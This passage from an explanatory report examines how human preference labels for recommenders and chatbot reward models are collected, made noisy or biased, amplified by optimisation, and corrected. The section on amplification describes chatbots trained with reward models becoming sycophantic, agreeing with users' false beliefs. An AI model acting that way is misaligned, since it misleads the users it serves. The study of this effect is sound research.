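Even perfectly corrected watch time would measure what holds people's attention, which may not be what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like them.

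Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and among political tweets they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for political tweets, though the gap in ratings was modest. The participants were online workers who agreed to install a browser extension, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

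Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to what everyone should see. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, partisan and hostile tweets became less common, mostly because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to assemble a news feed for an invented person. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds drew on more reliable sources. The researchers had excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common a mismatch is. People may also like a feed more because they made it themselves.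 Still, choosing for somebody else is close to what Tournesol asks of its contributors, and these participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity when doing so.

The largest comparison comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026). Meta asked people partway through their video feed how well the video they had just watched matched their interests, and used the answers to test its existing rules for inferring interests.

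| | Earlier rules | Model trained on survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that people confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of confirmed matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Picking videos at random would have had a precision of 39%, only 9 points below the earlier rules. Always predicting "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than those rules.

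Behavioural records still have some value. The new model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of user behaviour, so behaviour did carry information about interests once survey answers were used to interpret it. In live tests with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Engagement and stated preference can therefore rise together, even though neither reliably replaces the other. If a contributor votes for the video they watched for less time, the mismatch is no reason to discard the vote.

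### Scrolling, eye movements and time on each answer

For text, the closest equivalent of a viewing record is a log of which passages appeared on screen. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some voters on compar:IA may not read both answers carefully, and that the site can't fully observe this. A scrolling log would catch some of these cases, because a rater can't have read the end of an answer if it never appeared on screen. It would miss raters who scroll to the bottom without reading. Analysts also need the window size, since a rater with a large monitor may never have to scroll.

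When both answers are visible at once, it is harder to measure the time spent on each, but eye tracking can do it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people evaluating chatbot answers and found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred answers. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that gaze is also linked to which image people prefer and how confident they are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference judgements with records of how annotators read.

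A long gaze, like a long watch time, is ambiguous. A rater may linger on a paragraph because it is useful or because it makes no sense. Using gaze to predict a choice that the rater is about to click adds little to the label. Gaze data would be more useful if they could predict which choices the rater will reverse a week later, or show when the rater has missed a factual error.

Mouse movements are easier to collect than gaze because they don't require a camera. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers in side-by-side boxes while software recorded the position of their gaze and mouse about every 0.1 seconds. The researchers used large type and wide line spacing to make the eye tracking more accurate, so participants had to scroll more than they would in an ordinary chat window.

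Some errors don't show up in records of this kind. In Wu's experiment, participants who missed a swap wrote reasons of about the same length as their genuine ones and took about as long to write them, so neither measure would have alerted a developer to the swap.

### Confidence and slider movements

Tournesol planned from the start to use metadata to find its best judgements. Hoang and colleagues explain that it recorded response times and slider movements to identify ratings based on "thoughtful reflections". Their longer-term aim was to learn volitions, meaning what people would want to prefer if they thought about it, rather than what they prefer by instinct. For example, someone might instinctively choose celebrity gossip over a first-aid lesson but, on reflection, want YouTube to recommend the lesson.

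In 2021 this was a research plan. Slow decisions aren't necessarily thoughtful, and slider movements are just as ambiguous. A contributor who moves the slider towards A, then crosses the middle and stops on B's side, may have changed their mind or may only have been trying out the control. Tournesol could test the idea by asking people to repeat some comparisons and checking whether those who crossed the middle reverse their choice more often.

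Asking raters how sure they are is more direct. In 2021, Tournesol's scoring software used contributors' 0-to-3 confidence ratings to set both their own scores and their influence on the global scores. The three-day retest of ChatGPT users weakly supports this approach, because participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. But they had rated the strength of their preference rather than their confidence in it, and someone can be certain that one video is slightly better than another.

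People also use confidence scales differently, just as they do rating scales, so weighting judgements by reported confidence gives more influence to people who tend to report high confidence. Comparing each person's high-confidence judgements with their own low-confidence ones is safer.

### Order, session, version and language

Developers should store the order in which each rater actually saw the items, even if the software randomises it, because a fault in the randomisation would otherwise go unnoticed. They should also store each pair's place in the session. More errors towards the end could be a sign of fatigue, but only if different raters see the pairs in different orders, since the later pairs might otherwise just be harder.

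The interface version matters because the same number can mean different things in different versions. Tournesol's slider ran from 0 to 100 in 2021, with 50 in the middle, and now runs from −10 to 10. If the direction stayed the same, a stored value of 10 was once a strong vote for the left-hand video and is now the strongest possible vote for the right-hand one.

The items being compared can also change. Open models on compar:IA originally ran without system prompts (hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour), while commercial models usually had them. Termignon and colleagues say this may have put open models at a disadvantage, and the site has since made its policy more consistent. The same model may therefore have behaved differently in votes collected before and after the change.

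They also suspect that delays affect votes. If the site waits until both answers are ready before showing either, a voter can't tell which model was slow. Recording when each answer appeared on screen would show whether speed could have influenced the choice.

Language data can show that a rater was working in a second language, which might make them miss errors or favour simpler prose. But language also tends to correlate with country, education and subject matter. A difference between French and Danish votes on compar:IA could come from the voters, their prompts or how well the models handle each language.

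### One vote with three possible records

Suppose a Tournesol contributor compares A, a six-minute explainer about vaccines, with B, a 40-minute lecture on the same subject. The contributor votes that A deserves wider recommendation and leaves the slider at 7 out of 10 on A's side. Any of these three invented records could accompany that vote:

| | Watched both | Saw little of B | No viewing history |
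|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A watched | 100% | 100% | Unknown |
| Share of B watched | 95% (38 minutes) | 4% (96 seconds) | Unknown |
| How B reached the contributor | Search | Autoplay | Unknown |
| Device | Desktop | Phone | Desktop |
| Time taken to vote | 25 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Slider | Towards B, then back to A | Straight to A | Straight to A |
| Confidence | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The contributor who watched both videos was in a good position to compare them. They preferred A, but watch time alone would have suggested B, since they spent 38 minutes on B and six on A. The slider's path is consistent with a close decision but doesn't prove it by itself.

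The contributor who saw 96 seconds of B may have judged it by a slow introduction. Their high confidence doesn't rule this out, because people can be sure about a video they have barely seen. But if the lecturer made a false claim about vaccines in the first minute, 96 seconds may have been enough. The platform could check by inviting the contributor to watch a later passage and vote again.

Without a viewing history, the six-second response does not show whether the contributor paid attention, because they may have watched both videos on a television or turned off history for privacy. Treating missing history as proof of inattention would reduce the influence of people who protect their privacy, and their preferences may differ from everyone else's.

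### What these records reveal about the rater

Metadata that helps interpret a vote can also help identify the voter. In Safonov and Vatolin's study, nearly 10,000 people used more than 300 device models, an average of about 33 people per model. If a tenth of those 33 used the same interface language, and a third of that group usually voted late at night, only one person would match all three details. Recording only whether the screen is small, medium or large would preserve much of the useful information and leave thousands of people in each group.

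Viewing history is more sensitive because it can expose health worries, religion or politics. Hoang and colleagues recognise that social and political pressure makes some judgements dangerous to publish. The 2021 design therefore let contributors rate a video privately, and Tournesol released a comparison only if both of its videos had public ratings. Private comparisons still affected the global scores, so outsiders couldn't fully reproduce those scores from the public data.

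compar:IA protects its visitors by collecting no demographic information, which limits what analysts can learn from the votes. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI, which would recover some of that information from people willing to give it.

Developers can reduce the risk by storing summaries instead of complete viewing logs. For many purposes, a summary such as "played at least 90% of both videos within the past week" is just as useful.

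| Field | What it can help to show | Evidence for preference labels | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, screen size and sound | Whether the rater could see and hear the items properly | Indirect, from tests of picture quality | Low for a size band, higher for an exact model |
| Share of each video played, and when | Whether the rater had seen enough to compare them | Indirect, from research on watch time | High, because it exposes interests and beliefs |
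| How the video reached the rater | Whether they chose it or a recommender supplied it | Indirect, from studies of autoplay and recommendations | Moderate, because it exposes searches and habits |
| Scrolling and text on screen | Which passages the rater can't have read | Mostly reasoning | Low as a summary, moderate as a full log |
| Gaze and mouse position | Where the rater's attention went | Direct for links with preference, but not for whether a choice is correct | High, because it may reveal reactions the rater didn't mean to share |
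| Item order and place in session | Position effects, practice and fatigue | Direct for order, mixed for fatigue | Low |
| Stated confidence | Which of a rater's judgements are shakier | Indirect, from a small retest of preference strength | Low |
| Slider movements | Possible hesitation or a change of mind | A research aim at Tournesol in 2021 | Low by itself |
| Interface version | Whether old and new votes mean the same thing | Documented changes at Tournesol and compar:IA | Very low |
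| Language | Whether the rater may have misread an item | Mostly reasoning | Low for common languages, high in small groups |

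## What noisy and biased labels do to the trained model

Metadata can show which judgements are doubtful, but a developer also needs to know how much they harm the trained model. Random errors mainly shrink the gaps between the model's scores, whereas a bias that annotators share shifts the scores themselves. Later training can make that bias much larger.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability p, and misclicks then reverse a share e of the labels, on easy and hard pairs alike. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and clicked correctly, or preferred B and misclicked:

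observed P(A over B) = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Here the flip rate e covers only these extra reversals. It leaves out the wavering between similar items that the Bradley–Terry model already expects.

Suppose the true score gap between A and B is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped at random. The flips lower A's expected share of wins from 73.1% to 63.9%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels learns the gap that would produce 63.9% without flips, which is ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57.

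| True gap | Learned gap, e = 0.1 | Learned gap, e = 0.2 | Learned gap, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

If each label is flipped with probability e, small gaps between the scores the model learns for two items are multiplied by about 1 − 2e. Wide gaps shrink by a larger proportion, because even the clearest winner can't be expected to get more than 1 − e of the labels. At e = 0.5, every gap is zero and the labels contain no information about which item people prefer.

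As long as the label error rate e is below 0.5, the better item in each pair still wins most of its labels, given enough of them. But to measure a close preference as well as error-free labels would, the developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

Label noise can make the full ranking wrong even when the model learns the right order for every compared pair. Suppose video A is 3 points better than C, and contributors compare the two directly. Video B is 2.5 points better than C, but contributors have only compared B with D and D with C, and D is 1.25 points from each. At e = 0.2, the model learns a gap of 1.22 between A and C. It learns 0.69 for each of the two steps from B to C, or 1.38 in total, so it ranks B above A. This could matter on Tournesol, where contributors have compared only a tiny fraction of the hundreds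 of millions of possible pairs.

### More labels don't remove a shared bias

A shared bias of 0.5 towards the longer answer can reverse the order of a pair. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3, it would win 57% of the labels without the bias, but it wins only 45% with it. The shorter answer still gets a majority of 100 labels by luck about one time in seven, but it practically never gets a majority of 10,000.

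Adding random flips at e = 0.2 to this bias would shrink the wrong gap from 0.2 to 0.12 but wouldn't reverse it.

Testing on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the problem either. On pairs like this one, a biased model that picks the longer answer matches 55% of the labels, so it scores higher than a model that picks the better answer, which matches 45%.

### Flipping labels on purpose

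Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed how readily people accept a swapped answer. Wu also tested how swapped labels affect reward models, using two models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu trained each model several times on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random, and tested it on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, only when 50% were flipped. The reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one on average, shrank much sooner. It halved at 16.3% of labels flipped for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one, according to Wu's fitted curves.

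The flip-rate formula predicts that the margin will halve by 25% flips at the latest, and earlier if many gaps are wide. The small model's result fits this prediction, but the larger model's doesn't. The larger model's figure was interpolated between tests at 30% and 50%, and a model that sees each label only once may not match the label frequencies exactly. The larger model's size may have made it more robust, but the two models also differ in design and training settings.

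Part of the contrast between margin and accuracy comes from errors in the test labels. If 24.5% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, as the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers suggested, even a perfect model would match only 75.5% of them. If the model's errors are also independent of the raters', each one-point difference in measured accuracy would correspond to about two points of true accuracy, so the 4.5-point loss at 30% flips would be a true loss of almost 9 points.

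A smaller margin does no harm by itself, because halving every score gap leaves the same answer with the highest score. Changes in order are more worrying, and they can occur with little change in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model made a different choice from a model trained on unaltered labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, particularly on pairs with nearly equal scores.

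Flipping labels made the model less confident but didn't teach it the opposite preferences. With 50% of the labels flipped, the share of test pairs that the model got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, while confident mistakes did not become more common.

### Flipping only the close pairs

Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the training signal. The small model's choices then differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Flipping the pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, and the two models' choices differed on 23% of test pairs.

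Wu's explanation is that the model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This holds for correct labels, which hardly affect a score gap that is already wide. But a flipped label has its largest effect when the gap is wide, so flipping the easy pairs should also have done a lot of damage. The result needs to be replicated on other datasets before anyone concludes that mistakes on easy pairs are harmless.

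The experiment is also harsher than ordinary rater error. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but they still get some of those pairs right. Reversing every close pair consistently trains the model in the wrong direction, which is closer to bias than to noise.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu tested whether flipped labels also worsen the answers a user would get, using best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N chatbot answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on different amounts of flipped data each picked one answer per prompt. The model trained on unaltered labels then scored the chosen answers.

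Selecting answers with a clean reward model raised that judge's scores by 0.335 over picking at random. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%, as expected when the labels contain no information.

Every reward model's own scores kept rising as N grew, even when half of its training labels were wrong. The highest of N scores tends to rise with N even if the scores are random. For example, the highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer therefore can't conclude that answers are getting better because the reward score rises during selection.

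The judge was trained on HH-RLHF and has whatever biases that dataset's raters had. So the test measures how far the other models departed from the clean one, which may differ from how much worse people would find their answers.

Statistical tests can detect flipped labels by comparing a suspect model's predictions with those of a clean model. Wu's single-model test detected the flips in 64% of cases when 10% of labels were flipped, and in every case when 20% were. But the test needs a model known to be clean, and a developer with clean labels would train on those instead.

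### Evidence that models tolerate noise

Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the answers chosen by a reward model improve as it gets more training data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, which gave them a "true" score for every answer. They then trained much smaller reward models on its choices in up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt.

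The best true score that selection could reach rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In the paper's simplified theory, growth is this slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons can't do much more than identify the best of those answers, and the best of a random sample improves slowly as the sample grows.

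In a noisy version, the large model's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted its scores. The √(log M) curve still accounted for about 95–96% of the variation between training runs of different sizes, compared with 99% for the same models without noise. A plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about equally well, so those results support slow growth in general more than this exact formula.

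A good fit means that the reward kept growing in the same pattern, but the noise could still have lowered the curve without changing its shape. The noise was also unusually benign. Bradley–Terry errors affect 50% of labels at a gap of 0, 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3, so they never reverse most of the labels on a pair. The training loss assumes exactly this pattern of errors, and the errors help the model estimate how close two answers are, whereas misclicks on easy pairs don't.

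Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested reward models that learn from graded labels in HelpSteer2, which ran from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The method learns the boundaries between grades from the data instead of fixing in advance how large a score gap each grade should represent.

When the researchers moved every training label one grade up or down, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The direction of each shift was random, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a shared bias, although the researchers call the shifts systematic. The shifts also never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 could only become 0 or +2.

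They then replaced some labels with random grades. A random grade reverses the original preference three times out of seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences.

| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

With 21% of preferences reversed, the score fell by 8.6 points. Wu's small model lost 2.5 points at a similar flip rate, or about 5 after allowing for errors in the test labels. The paper that emphasises robustness therefore found a larger drop in accuracy than the one that emphasises damage. Training set size is one likely reason, since HelpSteer2 has about 8,700 training pairs and HH-RLHF has 160,800. Chance may also have contributed, because scores in the grade-shifting test varied by almost 4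 points with no clear trend.

The effect of noisy labels also depends on what the model could do before training. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, randomly flipped labels for a standard reward model and for one that writes out criteria and a judgement before giving a score. The standard model's best performance fell steadily as the flip rate rose, reaching chance at 50%. The model that wrote judgements did slightly better with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with none, and partly recovered during training at 50%. It can't have learned to do this from the labels, because they contain no information at a 50% flip rate. It had earlier training to draw on, and its underlying language model already scored 78.1% on RewardBench before any of this training.

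| Study | Errors added | Training comparisons | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Random flips, or every label on close or easy pairs | 160,800 | Score margin, accuracy and best-of-64 selection |
| Aouad and colleagues | Bradley–Terry errors, mostly on close pairs | 600 to 300,000 | How reward grows with more data |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | One-grade shifts or random grades | About 8,700 | Benchmark accuracy |

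These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Errors that behave like Bradley–Terry noise mostly add expense, because the developer can compensate by buying more labels. Uniform flips weaken the signal and occasionally disturb the ranking. Errors that reverse most labels on a particular kind of pair are much more dangerous, and collecting more data doesn't fix them.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests biased label errors, using flips that depend on answer length and push a chatbot towards shorter answers. One training method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training once these flips reached 20%. A method that copes with random flips may therefore not cope with biased ones.

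### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A reward model's errors matter most when a developer trains a chatbot to get high scores from it. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If the penalty has strength λ, the ideal result for any two answers X and Y to the same prompt is

new odds of X over Y = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to follow their hypothetical effect of strain on raters, which moves an evenly matched pair from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 to the score gap. Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to give the comforting answer or the practical one, and the reward model would otherwise have scored them equally. With some illustrative values of λ, the result would be:

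| Penalty strength λ | Chance of the comforting answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 92% |

A bias of 3 percentage points among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot. If random label flips halve every score gap, the effect on training is the same as doubling the penalty λ, so a developer can offset it by halving λ. But this also restores the effect of any bias the raters share.

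Best-of-N selection can amplify a reward model's bias even when the bias changes scores only slightly. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer slightly above every correction. If the developer generates eight answers and picks the highest-scoring one, the user gets an agreeing answer 94% of the time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) prove that whether agreement becomes more or less common depends on the covariance between agreement and reward across the original chatbot's answers. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

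A majority preference for agreement isn't always enough to make the trained model agree more. In a hypothetical set of ten pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, a score gap of 0.41. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% prefer it, a gap of −4.60. The average gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so light optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so it could still increase agreement.

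Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each question, a chatbot wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

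These averages predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. As N grew, it picked agreeing answers more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that a tilted reward changes a chatbot's behaviour in the expected direction, but it doesn't show what caused the tilt. Raters may have favoured agreement, or the reward models may have been unable to identify the right answers.

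Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt, because that person may share its misconception. In the comparison of public datasets, answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morals or relationships did much better among Chatbot Arena voters than among HH-RLHF crowdworkers, which fits this conjecture. A proper test would have the prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers.

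Amplification can also make a bias harder to correct with new labels. Raters can show whether they prefer agreement or correction only when a pair contains one answer of each kind. If 30% of a chatbot's answers agree with a false belief, 42% of random pairs will contain both kinds. If 94% agree, only 11% of pairs will.

### When recommendations decide what people compare

Recommenders have a similar feedback loop. Tournesol's extension recommends high-scoring videos and invites people to compare what they have just watched. A low-scoring video therefore gets fewer viewers, and so fewer comparisons that could correct its score.

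Showing a video more often doesn't directly raise its Bradley–Terry score, which depends on how often the video wins, not on how many comparisons it has. In a recommender that ranks videos by total watch time, extra showings can raise a video's rank because each one can add to the total. But an early error can still persist in several ways with pairwise labels.

A platform may stop collecting evidence about a good video too soon. Suppose each of 100 good videos would win 60% of comparisons with typical videos. The platform collects five comparisons for each and stops recommending any video that loses most of them. It would drop about 32 of the good videos by chance, or 39 if misclicks reversed 20% of the labels. With 25 comparisons each and no misclicks, it would drop about 15.

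If early labels happen to underrate a good video, it stops being shown and gets no more comparisons, so the error never averages out. Random noise thus becomes a lasting bias against that video. Mediocre videos that are overrated early are still shown, so later comparisons can correct the error.

Displayed scores can strengthen a bias with each round of comparisons. Suppose contributors overrate charming presenters by 0.5, and each displayed score gap shifts the next round of judgements by a fraction k of that gap. If each round of comparisons replaces the last, the bias settles at 0.5 / (1 − k). When k is 0.2, the bias reaches 0.63, and a charming video beats an equally useful plain one 65% of the time, instead of 62% without this feedback. When k is 0.8, the bias reaches 2.5 and the charming video wins 92% of the time. The laboratory experiments with artificial ratings suggest that k is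 above zero, but they are a poor guide to its size here because they measured ratings of television programmes.

The loop can also worsen the shortage of critics. If a recommender shows mathematics videos only to fans, nearly all later comparisons will come from fans too.

These examples are calculations, and the measured evidence covers only part of the loop. The YouTube Shorts experiment showed how strongly watch time can affect exposure. But its automated viewers had no preferences, so it can't show whether people's next judgements would reinforce or correct the change.

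A platform could measure the rest by asking randomly chosen contributors to compare a random sample of low-scoring videos with recommended ones. If the low-scoring videos won more often than their scores predicted, the loop would have been hiding videos that deserved a wider audience.

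## What can be corrected after the labels are collected

After the labels are collected, a developer can still correct some errors by calculation. Every correction needs information that a single label doesn't contain, such as a second label for the same pair or an estimate of how often raters misclick. Random errors are the easiest to correct. Correcting a bias that raters share takes more information, some of which can't be obtained by collecting more votes.

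| What the developer must know | Method | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters' choices on each pair | Majority vote | Independent errors |
| Which rater gave each label | Rater-reliability model | The influence of careless raters |
| The flip rate | Noise-corrected loss | The shrinking of score gaps |
| Roughly how many labels are wrong, and which items are alike | Dropping labels that clash with similar ones | Isolated errors |
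| Which feature sways raters, and how much it should count | Bias model | A shared lean towards that feature |
| A small set of trusted labels | Calibration | An average difference from the trusted labels |
| The make-up of the population | Reweighting | The excess influence of overrepresented groups |

### Several raters for each pair

If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs, and exactly two on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority vote of 15 such raters is right 95% of the time.

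Shared errors limit this improvement. Suppose one pair in ten contains a confident falsehood that fools every rater, and each rater is right 77.8% of the time on the rest, or 70% overall. A majority of three is right on 78.6% of pairs, about the same as if their errors were independent. But a majority of 15 is right on only 89%, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%.

Majority votes are also an expensive way to get training data. To measure a close preference across many similar pairs, a developer needs 6.3 single labels with a 30% flip rate to match each error-free label. Taking the majority of three judgements lowers the flip rate to 21.6%, so 3.1 majority labels are enough, but they require 9.3 judgements. If the model can generalise between pairs, collecting single labels on more pairs is cheaper.

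Comparisons of different pairs can also be checked against each other when the pairs share items. In simulations, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. At that rate, 2,000 videos would need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as 1,000.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

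Repeated labels are more useful for finding out which raters to trust. If errors are independent, three raters' agreement reveals their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose Ann agrees with Bob on 58% of pairs and with Cal on 58%, while Bob and Cal agree on 52%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then

Ann's accuracy = (1 + √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04)) / 2 = 90%

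The same calculation gives 60% for both Bob and Cal. A majority vote of the three would be right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use Ann's labels alone.

With many raters who each judge only some of the pairs, the usual tool is a model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. In its simplest form, it runs in a loop:

1. Guess the right answer to each pair by majority vote.
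2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, by comparing their choices with the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving each rater a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one who chooses at random gets zero. The full model uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. It also gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, which would reveal a rater who usually chooses correctly when the better item is on the left but often chooses wrongly when it is on the right.

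Crowd-BT, published in 2013, combines this idea with Bradley–Terry scores, so it can use raters who never judged the same pair. Each rater has a reliability r, and

P(rater chooses A) = r × P(A over B) + (1 − r) × P(B over A)

This is the formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate of 1 − r for each rater.

Both models assume that there is one right answer and that raters differ only in how well they find it. Suppose seven raters choose the shorter answer 80% of the time and three choose the more detailed one 80% of the time. The loop will choose the short answer for nearly every pair and estimate the other three raters' accuracy at about 20%. Each of them then gets a weight of −1.4, so their votes for a detailed answer count as evidence against it. Raising negative weights to zero would stop this reversal, but the final labels would still not reflect the three raters' preference.

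The same can happen to three specialists who notice a mistake that seven other raters miss. Pairs with known answers can prevent this by replacing some of the guesses. When the goal is to learn what people want, a retest is a better way to tell careless raters from those with unusual tastes.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and many don't identify the rater. If the developer knows the flip rate e, they can change the training loss instead. Let w be the item that won according to the label and l the item that lost. L(w,l) is the ordinary loss for that label, and L(l,w) is the loss if the label had pointed the other way. The corrected loss is

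((1 − e) × L(w,l) − e × L(l,w)) / (1 − 2e)

The first term keeps most of the ordinary loss. The second subtracts the loss that flipped labels are expected to add, and the division restores the original scale.

To see why this works, suppose A should have won, and write L_A for the loss on a label for A and L_B for the loss on a label for B. The developer sees a label for A with probability 1 − e and one for B with probability e. Averaged over the two, the top of the fraction is

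(1 − e) × ((1 − e) × L_A − e × L_B) + e × ((1 − e) × L_B − e × L_A) = (1 − 2e) × L_A

The L_B terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L_A, the loss on a label with no flips.

The correction is only as good as the estimate of e. If the true flip rate is 10%, the model will learn these score gaps from plenty of labels:

| True gap | Gap learned assuming e = 0 | Assuming e = 0.1 | Assuming e = 0.2 |
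|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 3.00 | No limit |

In the last case, the better item wins 86% of the labels, but it could win at most 80% if 20% were really flipped. The loss therefore keeps falling no matter how wide the gap gets.

Agreement between raters is a poor basis for estimating e. The 24.5% flip rate implied by agreement on HH-RLHF includes raters' ordinary wavering between close answers. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that wavering, so using this rate for e would count it twice. Mistakes on very easy pairs are a better basis, because wavering contributes little to them.

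The corrected loss can fail even with the right value of e when each pair has only one label. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the corrected formula simplifies to the ordinary loss minus e × gap / (1 − 2e), where the gap is the score of the item labelled as preferred minus the score of the other. A large model that can fit each pair separately can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every gap, whether or not the label is right. Stopping training early or penalising extreme scores reduces this risk.

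The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, so applying it to biased labels can make the bias worse. In the earlier example, the short answer is better by 0.3 but wins only 45% of labels because raters favour length. If a developer treats this as random noise with e = 0.2, the corrected share falls to 42%, and the gap in favour of the worse answer grows from 0.2 to 0.34.

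### Dropping labels that clash with similar ones

Flip rates usually differ between items because some answers are harder to judge than others. Pan and colleagues' method, *SelectiveRM*, allows for this by comparing labels on similar items. It needs an estimate of the overall share of wrong labels, but not of the error rate for each item.

The method works with ratings of single answers. A fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then matches labels to the reward model's predictions. Each match has a penalty, which is the distance between the two texts plus the difference between the label and the prediction. Suppose a rater marks a correct answer about wine stains as bad, but similar answers have high predicted scores. Every match for that label has a large penalty, because it pairs the label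 with either a similar text that has a different predicted score or a text about something else.

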